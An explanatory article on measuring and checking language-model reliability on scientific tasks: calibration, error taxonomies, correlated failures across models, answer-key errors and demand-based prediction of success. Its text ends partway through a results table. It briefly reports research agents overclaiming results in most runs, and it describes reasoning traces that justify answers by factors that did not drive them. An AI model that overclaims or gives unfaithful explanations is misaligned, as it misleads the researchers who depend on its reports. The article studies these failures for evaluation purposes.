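# Finding Where Language Models Are Reliable on Scientific Tasks and Making Their Outputs Checkable

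## Scientific tasks, reliability and what checking an answer involves

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it has received. Researchers now give these models scientific tasks of every size, such as answering a single technical question, predicting the result of an experiment, analysing a dataset, reviewing the literature and sometimes carrying out a whole study. A model's reliability on a task has two parts: how often it is right under stated conditions, and whether a researcher can recognise those conditions before using the answer. The second part matters at least as much as the first, because a researcher who could tell in advance which answers to trust could tolerate a fairly high error rate.

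The best models of December 2026 can help settle famous open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had discovered working with the company's model Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Models have done less well on more ordinary laboratory problems. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), even the best setup scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two chemical identification tasks, though the models tested were older than today's best.

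### How a model produces an answer

A program first cuts the input into tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position using information from the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, or activation. From the final hidden state at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

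No step in that cycle checks whether the sentence is true. If a chemist asks for a reaction yield, the model calculates the probabilities of "92" and "78" the same way whether or not anyone has measured either figure, and a wrong number reads as fluently as a right one.

Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. Every token in the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the trace can change the answer. But the hidden states also carry information that never appears in the text, and a trace may leave out whatever determined the answer.

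Two further arrangements, retrieval and agents, give the model material from outside. In retrieval, a program fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. The answer can draw on the documents, on patterns learned in training, or on both, and it looks the same in each case. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It might request a database search, receive the result, write some code, receive the output, and so on until it stops. The surrounding program, called the scaffold, prompts the model, runs its tools and returns the results.

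### What an average score leaves out

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A researcher who asks it a hundred new questions of the same kind should expect about twenty wrong answers, with no indication of which ones they are.

The 80% may not even apply to the question at hand. Take a benchmark of 100 questions, 60 of which ask for textbook facts and 40 for comparisons between experimental results. A model that gets 57 facts and 23 comparisons right scores 80%. Its accuracy on comparisons is 57.5%, and a chemist with a comparison to make needs that number. Long tasks make things worse. If a study takes ten steps, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others, all ten come out right about 11% of the time. (Real steps are rarely independent, and an agent sometimes catches an earlier slip, so this is a rough guide only.)

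The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes poor performance from unstable performance, which looks adequate but shifts when the task changes slightly. A benchmark that asks each question once, in one wording, can count an unstable answer as a success.

A researcher would do better with a score attached to each answer, high for right ones and low for wrong ones. The usual measure of how well a score separates the two is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that attaches "80% sure" to every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer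 has the same score, so the researcher cannot use the scores to tell which answers are wrong.

### Five questions about one output

In an invented example, a chemist asks a model which of two catalysts, A or B, gives the higher yield in a reaction, and asks for sources. (Yield is the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the maximum the starting materials could produce.) The model answers that A gives 92% and B gives 78%, with a stated confidence of 90%. It explains that a bulky group attached to A's metal atom speeds up the slowest step of the reaction, and it cites a journal article. The chemist can ask five separate questions about this output.

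| Question | Name of the property | What would help settle it here |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | Correctness | Running both catalysts under the chemist's own conditions |
| Is its confidence calibrated? | Calibration | Counting, over many questions, how often answers stated at 90% turn out right |
| Does the reasoning show what determined the answer? | Reasoning faithfulness | Changing details of the question, both those in the explanation and others, and seeing which ones move the answer |
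| Does the citation support the claim? | Citation support | Reading the article |
| Did the model use that source? | Source use | Removing or altering the article in the input and asking again |

For some tasks, a machine can settle whether an answer is correct. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on four grounds in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code; *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs all 175,187 modules compiling without an error. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem exactly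 matched the library's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, also accepted the proof.

That is about as certain as correctness can be, but it came with almost no explanation. Alpöge published no accompanying paper in ordinary language, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the code as almost unreadable for people.

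Two of the four grounds concern the statement rather than the steps of the proof, because a flawless proof of the wrong theorem is no use. The chemist has a similar worry, since a yield of 92% may be a true figure for a different solvent or different starting materials. But the chemist has no equivalent of the proof checker, so somebody has to run the reaction or a specialist has to judge from the literature. Researchers call a human expert's judgement a gold label when they use it as the reference for testing an automatic method, and its reliability depends on the expert.

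A model's stated confidence needs a separate check even when its answer is right. Catalyst A may be better, but the model's 90% confidence may be worthless if it gives 90% to every answer and is right six times in ten. Even a well-calibrated model should be wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives at 90%, and this may be one of them. The chemist can't tell from a single answer which of these situations applies.

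Suppose the model tends to pick whichever catalyst the question names first. This is plausible, since Song and colleagues list several studies in which the order of the information affected the output. The chemist writes "A or B" and gets A, with a paragraph explaining the choice by A's bulky group, while a colleague who writes "B or A" gets B, with an equally plausible paragraph about B. The chemist's answer is correct, and the explanation may be sound chemistry, but the bulky group played no part in the choice. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the model to do well on other pairs of catalysts that differ in the same way, but would have no good reason to.

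A citation to a real article may still fail to establish the claim. The article may report 92% for A but contain no measurement of B, so it supports one number but not the comparison. Or it may report both figures exactly as the model gives them, but later work may have shown that the measurements were faulty, in which case the citation supports a false claim. Reading every cited article takes time, so researchers also use a verifier, a model or program that judges whether a passage supports a claim. They test the verifier against gold labels.

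Source use is the easiest of the five to overlook. Even if the article does compare the two catalysts and the figures match, the model may have produced its answer from patterns it learned in training and attached the article afterwards because the title fitted. This matters little for this one answer, since the chemist can rely on the article. It becomes a problem if the article retrieved for the next question contradicts what was common in the training data and the chemist assumes that the model will follow the article. Papers in this area use "citation faithfulness" sometimes for citation support and sometimes for source use, so a reader has to check which one a given result measures.

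An agent that runs a whole study may report dozens of claims, and these questions arise for each one. A reader can pursue the questions only if the agent or its scaffold has kept an evidence chain, which is a recorded link from a claim to the paper, data, code or log that supports it.

### DENDRAL and present models

DENDRAL, an early program that a group at Stanford began in 1965, routinely produced such a record. It worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. The chemist must then find a structure that would produce those fragments.

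Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, describe the program's three phases. First it compared each group on a list of known chemical groups with the spectrum, and made one list of groups that might be present and another of groups that could not be. Next it generated the possible structures that agreed with both lists. Finally it predicted a spectrum for each candidate, discarded the candidates whose predicted spectrum was incompatible with the real one, and ranked the rest by how well they matched.

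Chemists could inspect the program's results because its generator covered every possible structure exactly once and dropped a candidate only for reasons stated explicitly in the constraints, as Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues explain in *DENDRAL* (1993). In one sample session, a chemist entered the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and a few facts about the compound, including that it had no methyl groups and no rings of three or four atoms. The program built 18 skeletons with placeholders for the known groups, then expanded the placeholders to produce 47 complete structures. A chemist who wondered why some other structure was missing could look for the constraint that had excluded it. The program's builders also expected it to record the initial conditions, the intermediate conclusions, the whole exchange with the chemist, and a trace of its reasoning steps.

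The trace also helped find mistakes. In a condensed dialogue published by Buchanan and colleagues, a chemist notices that a predicted spectrum contains peaks that should not be there. The programmer reruns the example, this time displaying which major functions ran and what each returned, and they eventually find that the programmer had misunderstood a chemical rule.

DENDRAL still made mistakes. In a small comparison with chemists, it missed the correct structure on the last problem, while a postdoctoral researcher had narrowed it down to two. The program also didn't offer interactive explanations. Its openness took a lot of work to achieve. Lindsay and colleagues estimated that encoding its chemical knowledge took thousands of hours, for a program that handled one family of problems and molecules of up to roughly 100 atoms.

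Current models cover far more subjects than DENDRAL, but they have no list of constraints to consult. Ríos-García and colleagues draw the same contrast in their study of research agents. A researcher who has a model's files can read out every hidden state, but these are numbers without labels for a catalyst, a yield or a rule. Song and colleagues note that models remain largely black boxes, which researchers usually assess by their behaviour on carefully chosen tasks.

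Researchers can examine a model's hidden states with probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether the answer is correct. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the hidden states, but the model may not use it in its own computation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single features will be easier to interpret than the raw vector. Unlike DENDRAL's rules, whose meanings were known because chemists had supplied them, learned features have no given meaning, so researchers have to propose one for each feature and then test it.

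## Sorting wrong answers by task, step and cause

A researcher can learn a lot from a model's wrong answers before looking at any hidden states. If fifteen of twenty wrong answers involve choosing a statistical test, the researcher can choose the tests by hand and leave the rest of the work to the model. This division of work isn't possible when the wrong answers have nothing in common.

### Labelling the first error

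The obvious method is to read each wrong answer and note where the error occurred. Shi, Ren and colleagues did this for data analysis in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026). They generated 50 synthetic datasets from equations that the models never saw, so that code could compute the right answer to each question. They used six types of question. Descriptive questions ask for a summary of the measurements, exploratory questions ask for patterns worth following up, and inferential questions ask whether a pattern holds beyond the sample. Predictive questions ask for unmeasured values, causal questions ask for the effect of an intervention, and mechanistic questions ask for the process that produced the result.

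They sorted the errors into five types, which follow the order of the steps in an analysis. In the invented examples below, a chemist uploads a table of 60 reactions and asks whether catalyst A gives a higher yield than catalyst B at the same temperature.

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model misreads the question or its limits | It reports which single reaction had the highest yield |
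| Variable | It analyses the wrong columns | It compares how much starting material reacted, instead of the yield |
| Function | It picks the wrong method or misapplies the right one | It compares two plain averages, although the reactions with A ran hotter |
| Relationship | It misdescribes how the variables affect each other | It adjusts for temperature but assumes that yield always rises with it, when yield peaks at 80 °C |
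| Conclusion | Its final claim goes beyond the analysis | It finds a difference well within the noise and declares A better |

Shi and colleagues labelled only the first error in each wrong answer, then divided the count for each error type by the number of questions on which that type could occur. Function errors were most common on predictive questions, at 37.7%, compared with 23.0% on inferential and 13.4% on descriptive ones. Relationship errors were the most common type on mechanistic (32.1%) and exploratory (29.9%) questions. Among the subjects, physics had the highest rate of variable errors, 14.5%, because models would retrieve the right equation but apply it to the wrong quantity or unit.

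The mix of errors also varies by model. Two small Llama models often had rates of variable errors above 30%. Stronger models made fewer variable errors, and their remaining failures came later in the analysis. GPT-5.4's were mostly function errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had more relationship errors. GPT-5.4 got 94.75% of the open-ended descriptive questions right but only 34.5% of the predictive ones. Users of a model this strong can probably spend less time checking that it read the right column and more checking that the method suits the question.

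Part of this shift may come from the labelling rule. A weak model that picks the wrong column (a variable error) may also pick the wrong test (a function error), but the rule counts only the variable error. Once a better model stops making variable errors, the labels start to include function errors that they previously missed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may undercount errors that follow from earlier ones. Other schemes allow several labels for one piece of work. For example, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 research runs by agents and a different failure in 82.5%, so most runs had both.

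Reading thousands of wrong answers is slow, so *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read them. The model receives the question, the reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It lists what a right answer needs, checks the wrong answer against the list, and writes a short label for the first major error. A model then merges these labels into categories, one batch at a time, and assigns each error to a category. This process produced 17 categories from about 7,000 errors made by 83 models on 35 datasets.

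According to Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, about 44% of the errors on three benchmarks known for hard reasoning had little to do with reasoning. They were mistakes such as miscalculations, miscounts and missing parts of the answer. But that figure depends heavily on how errors are categorized. Their "computation error" category includes faulty derivations, which many physicists would call reasoning failures.

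Human annotators have the same difficulty. The paper introducing MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, reports a manual review that attributed 39% of GPT-4o's errors to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to "other". The automatic method, run on the same benchmark, had no "other" category and split one of the human categories in two. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also had a second model choose between each assigned label and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned label 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy because a random alternative will often be plainly wrong.

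A label also doesn't establish a cause. Suppose a model compares two plain averages when it should have adjusted for temperature. It may have overlooked the temperature column, failed to recall a method it had learned, or never learned how to adjust. "Function error" fits all three causes, and each has a different remedy. Annotators usually have only the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

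### Adding the missing knowledge

To find a cause, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answers change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* by varying how much relevant knowledge they gave a model. They first combined reasoning-heavy parts of ten existing science benchmarks into SciReas, a suite of 15,567 questions, and then applied a procedure called KRUX to some of these benchmarks.

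In KRUX, a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, works through a question and then extracts the general facts from its reasoning trace. It writes each fact as a sentence that makes sense alone and doesn't mention the question or its answer options. KRUX then gives a weaker model these facts, followed by the question. If the weaker model does better than it did without the facts, it lacked knowledge, and if it still fails, the problem is more likely its reasoning.

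They tried this on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on versions of both that they had trained further on reasoning traces from mathematics and science. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | Question alone | With DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained on reasoning traces | 40.8% | 54.5% |
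| Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained on reasoning traces | 39.4% | 54.7% |

For Qwen, the facts added 11.9 points, the training added 5.5, and both together added 19.2. For Llama, the gains were 15.4, 11.3 and 26.6 points. Both combined gains are close to the sum of the separate ones, which suggests that lack of facts and weak reasoning were largely separate problems. Facts taken from a model's own trace made almost no difference (34.2% for Qwen, 29.1% for Llama), so the gain from the facts did not come simply from a longer prompt.

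Li and colleagues point out that this experiment can't separate facts the model never learned from facts it failed to recall, so they ran another. They trained a version of Qwen on reasoning traces from mathematics alone, extracted the facts from the traces it wrote on science questions, and tested both versions on those facts. For the GPQA facts, the original scored 72.3% and the mathematics-trained version 73.0%, so the training had taught it almost nothing new. Yet when the original was given facts from the mathematics-trained version's traces, it scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 59.0% when given facts from its own traces. Much of the knowledge missing from the original's traces was therefore knowledge it already had but did not recall.

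A list of the facts that DeepSeek-R1 used also shows the weaker model which facts matter, and that makes a question easier even for a model that can already recall them all. Some of the apparent gain from added knowledge therefore comes from this selection. The tested models are also small and date from 2024, so recall may not be the main obstacle for today's best models. A researcher can run a version of the test on any model by asking each question several times with and without the relevant facts pasted in, then comparing the success rates.

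### Grouping tasks by which models pass them

Error labels and added facts both depend on someone's guess about what the model might lack. A method that assumes less is to run several models on the same tasks and group the tasks by which models pass and fail them. The small example below is invented.

| Task | Model W | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert the units of a rate constant | pass | pass | fail | fail |
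| 2. Calculate a dilution | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 3. Find the limiting reagent | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 4. Match a spectrum peak to an atom | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 5. Choose a structure from a spectrum | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Total passed | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

To compare two tasks, count the models that pass one and fail the other. Tasks 1 and 2 differ on no models, and tasks 1 and 4 differ on two, X and Y. Putting together the tasks with no differences gives one group with tasks 1, 2 and 3 and another with tasks 4 and 5. Only then does anyone read the tasks and notice that the groups look like calculation and spectra. (With real data, two tasks rarely match on every model, so a program groups those with few differences.)

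X and Y have similar totals, but Y is clearly the better choice for a chemist interpreting a spectrum. Grouping the tasks also reduces the testing needed. If we use only tasks 1 and 4, one from each group, and count task 1 three times and task 4 twice to match the group sizes, the scores are 5, 3, 2 and 0, the same as for the full set. Two tasks drawn at random might both be about spectra, which would make Y appear better than X overall.

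Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. The weighted sample orders all six correctly, for a tau of 1. The two spectrum tasks alone order three pairs correctly and one wrongly, and leave two tied, for a tau of (3 − 1)/6, or 0.33.

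A group is useful to a researcher only if it predicts how a new model will behave. One way to check is to hide one model's column, form the groups from the other columns, and then reveal one of the hidden results from each group. With Y's column hidden, the other columns give the same two groups. Y fails task 1 and passes task 4, so the groups predict that it will fail tasks 2 and 3 and pass task 5. All three predictions are correct.

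Real groups can have explanations unrelated to scientific knowledge. Suppose tasks 4 and 5 are multiple-choice questions whose correct option is C, and model Y picks C whenever it is unsure. The table would look the same even if Y knew nothing about spectra. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, across 24 models, the strongest structure beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters, and most of it was due to one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. Within a single model, questions seemed to succeed or fail together when they shared a random seed or a set of example questions in the prompt, and the effect vanished when Ali drew the answers independently. Anyone forming groups from pass/fail results should therefore rotate the options and count a question as passed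 only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation.

### What a second model's agreement is worth

In the invented table, W passes every task that X fails, so a chemist who asked both would at least see a disagreement. Comparing leading models is less useful for catching errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, a benchmark of 1,125 questions from 43 kinds of research task, or scenarios. Scores varied widely between scenarios. GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to available starting materials) and 23% on working out a structure from a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum.

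The best models from four companies (GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.8. Two models can get the same score on a scenario by failing on different halves of it, so the correlation alone doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. But all four models did make the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. Song, Lu and colleagues also collected the 86 questions that leading models most often missed. The standard models all scored below 12% on them, while the more expensive GPT-5-pro correctly answered nine that every other model got wrong.

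How much these shared failures matter follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Two models judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both models will accept the same 5 of every 1,000 false claims. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the overlap rises to 50 in 1,000. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' written verdicts. At that correlation, both models would accept about 21 in 1,000, roughly four times as many as if their errors were independent.

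Choosing the second model from another developer barely helped in tests of 15 open-weight models. Probes extracted each model's verdict from its hidden states. With one type of probe, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families accepted 8.9%. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families did slightly worse.

Asking models about both a claim and its negation can reveal shared errors without an answer key. Suppose a chemist asks two models, separately, whether catalyst A gives a higher yield than catalyst B and whether it does not. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both models accept both claims, the chemist knows, without running a reaction, that they share an error. The check misses the more worrying case, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

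Results on newer models are consistent with this, with some qualifications. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and looked for panels of five that would fail independently. They chose models whose answers to unrelated chat prompts had the least structure in common. Under majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from comparable panels chosen at random.

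The form of the question matters more. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave GPQA questions to a large pool of models. In multiple-choice form, at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 questions. With the options removed, every model tested was wrong on 10 of 79 questions, although the science was the same. When dozens of models choose among four options, some will pick the right one by luck, so multiple-choice tests hide many gaps in knowledge that the models share. This matters because researchers mostly ask open questions. However, models that are all wrong on an open question may give different wrong answers, and researchers can treat that disagreement as a warning.

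Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the best case for relying on agreement. In that study, models from four developers each solved a problem once, and their most common answer decided which of twelve candidate solutions to keep. On 30 competition mathematics problems from 2024, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for a majority vote among repeated answers from one model. Wrong answers in mathematics scatter, so a match between models means something. On GPQA the advantage was only 2.6 points, which could be chance, and all four models agreed on the same wrong option for 3% of the questions. (The GPQA figures are strangely low. The four-model vote scored about 37%, while the best single model in Chen's tests scored 85%, so something in the set-up may have held the models back.)

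Agreement between models is still evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions would be. It seems to be weakest on science questions, where models share misconceptions.

### Wrong answer keys and familiar questions

When several good models give the same "wrong" answer, they may be right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models all failed the same six of 46 GPQA questions, and its possible reasons include flawed questions and shared misconceptions. Wrong reference answers are a serious problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. For a study of reasoning in physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of its questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would have been marked wrong on those 16 and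 scored about 84%.

Errors in the answer key distort error analysis more as models improve. If the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions, a model that is right 90% of the time makes 98 real mistakes on the other 980, and another 18 of its right answers are marked wrong. A model that is right 99% of the time makes only about 10 real mistakes on those 980, but about 20 of its right answers are marked wrong. About two-thirds of the second model's recorded errors are therefore errors in the key, so anyone sorting its recorded errors into scope, variable and function would mostly be inventing explanations for correct answers.

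The same thing happens when researchers select the questions that models most often fail, because those questions are more likely to have wrong answer keys. An expert panel had reviewed every question in the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A laboratory that can have a specialist recheck only a few questions should start with those on which strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

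Questions seen in training cause the opposite mistake, where a model passes without needing the skill that the question is meant to test. The model may have read the question with its answer, or a textbook page so similar that recalling it is enough. Earlier benchmarks for discovering equations from data, for example, often used well-known equations, which a model could recite without learning anything from the data. *LLM-SRBench*, a newer benchmark, has 239 problems designed to make reciting less useful.

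Altered questions can test whether a model has memorized published ones. The researcher changes the numbers, the names or the quantity to solve for, keeps the required science the same, works out the new answer, and compares accuracy on the two versions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 published questions right but only 72 of the altered ones. Memory is one explanation, but the alterations may also have made the questions harder. To separate these effects, the researcher can write another 100 questions after the model's training ended and alter them in the same way. If accuracy is 3 points lower on the altered versions of the new questions, familiarity with the published wording probably accounts for about 15 points of the original 18-point drop.

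A simpler option is to drop the questions that may have leaked. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) did this in a study of event forecasts by three older models. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 on all 568 questions and 0.78 on the 414 left after the removal, so leaked questions did not explain why the models failed together.

Familiarity can help a model even when the exact question is new. Shi and colleagues noticed that their real datasets used standard variable names, which matched what models had learned in training and inflated scores on mechanistic questions. Replacing "temperature" and "yield" with "column 3" and "column 7" would remove that help, but also background knowledge that a chemist would be expected to use. A better test keeps the names and changes the data so that, for instance, yield falls where it should rise according to the textbook. A model that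 relies on the textbook instead of the data will report a rise.

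## Predicting success from what a task demands

Groups based on passes and failures help only if some models have already attempted the task. A chemist with a new question has no such record, but would like to know, before asking the model, whether it is likely to answer correctly.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Exam designers have long used item response theory for predictions of this kind. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of success is

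1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))),

where a sets how sharply success falls as questions get harder. Take a = 1.5 and a model with ability 3. On a question of difficulty 2, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. At difficulty 3 it is 50%, and at difficulty 4 about 18%. With a = 0.5 the curve is flatter, and the chances at difficulties 2 and 4 are 62% and 38%. (Some versions fix a at 1 for every question, and others add a minimum chance of success to allow for lucky guesses.)

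Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate them by finding the values that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. The estimates therefore depend on which models and questions are included. One reason is that the formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so researchers have to choose a zero point, often the average ability of the models tested. With that choice, a model's estimated ability falls when stronger models are added, even if its answers stay the same.

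The ranking of tasks by difficulty can also change with the pool of models. In the invented table of five chemistry tasks, model X passed the calculations and failed the spectra, while Y did the reverse. The spectra therefore rank as harder than the calculations in a pool made up mostly of models like X, and as easier in a pool of models like Y. Something similar seems to have happened with real models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the factors researchers extracted from language models' scores changed within months as new models appeared. One study found three underlying factors, and a later one found a single general factor.

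A new question also has no difficulty estimate until several models have answered it. Item response theory is still useful for comparing systems on a fixed set of tasks, and researchers have applied it to research agents, but in its standard form it can't help the chemist.

### Scoring a question's demands

Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring the text of the question with ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *Nature* published a revised version of their paper in 2026.

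Eighteen rubrics each describe one demand that a question can make, with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and three example questions for each level. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two are volume and atypicality. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need, and it separates the amount of work in a question from the level of ability it needs. For example, ten simple additions marked as a single question are easier to get wrong than one addition, but they need no better arithmetic. Atypicality is included because a model may have seen a common question in training.

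A nineteenth score, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues also used the rule of thumb that each extra level on any of the 18 scales cuts the share of people who could answer correctly by a factor of ten. Under this rule, about one person in 100 should be able to answer a level 3 question, and about one in 10,000 a level 5 question.

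GPT-4o scored one question against one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step and giving a whole number from 0 to 5. Scoring 16,108 questions from 63 tasks took 289,944 ratings. The questions include 412 on predicting chemical reactions and 380 on retrosynthesis, according to the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

The table shows the scores for one medical question, about a 58-year-old man.

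| Level | Demands at that level |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, recognising the limits of one's knowledge |
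| 0 | Abstraction, modelling other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

By these scores, the question is hard mainly because it needs specialist medical knowledge, while the reasoning is about high-school level. A model that reasons very well but knows little medicine should therefore struggle with it.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 question-and-rubric pairs, with three people rating each pair, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. They measured agreement with an index that equals 1 when raters give identical scores and about 0 when the scores scatter at random. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the human consensus. Researchers usually count 0.7 as good, but the index is lenient, since two raters who always differ by exactly one level on a six-level scale score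 about 0.83.

Some disagreements were larger. One question asked how much the enthalpy of sulfur dioxide rises between 298 K and 1500 K. Human raters put its demand for applied-science knowledge at 2, while GPT-4o put it at 4. GPT-4o then got the question wrong, so it may have been rating how hard the question was for itself. But across all 18 scales, Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between GPT-4o's disagreements with people and its wrong answers (−0.06 on average). Correlations on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, with about 50 questions per scale. Replacing GPT-4o with another large model, DeepSeek-V3, also made little difference to the predictions described below.

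### From scores to an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues run it on all the questions and calculate its success rate at each level of that scale. High demands tend to occur together, so they count a question only if none of its other demands is at a higher level. The medical question therefore counts only towards the success rates for applied-science knowledge. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates and define the model's ability as the level at which the curve passes 50%.

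Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, had an ability of 4.3 on natural-science knowledge. It had an even chance of succeeding on a task that demanded that level of knowledge, and its chance fell as the demand rose.

The model answered 62% of the questions behind this curve correctly. If someone copied the level 5 questions 500 times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability score either, because the scale comes from the rubrics.

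The 18 abilities make up the model's ability profile, which a researcher can compare with the demands of a question. In an example with four scales, Zhou and colleagues give a model abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the demands on three scales but falls two levels short on the second, so they predict that it will fail because of that shortfall. If the second scale were natural-science knowledge, the chemist might look up the relevant facts and add them to the prompt, or choose a model that knows more.

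In profiles of 15 models, ability on the knowledge scales mostly increased with model size, and small models trained to imitate larger ones did poorly on those scales. Models that write long reasoning traces did better on logical and quantitative reasoning and on identifying relevant information, even when they had only 7 billion parameters. They also did better at modelling other people's beliefs, although that result is based on only about 300 questions.

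### Predicting answers to new questions

Comparing two profiles by eye gives only a rough forecast. To get a numerical one, Zhou and colleagues train an assessor, a separate program that takes a question's 19 scores and outputs the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each model needs its own assessor, but once the scores and the model's results are available, training one takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

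They compared the assessor based on demand scores with three others that used different information. One was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, which took 300 hours on a graphics processor. Another used the average of the vectors for the question's words, which captures little more than its topic. The third used a single rating of the question's difficulty, from 1 to 5, given by GPT-4o. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The figures for the demand scores and the single rating are from the *Nature* version, and the other two rows are from the preprint.

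| What the assessor used | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand scores | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
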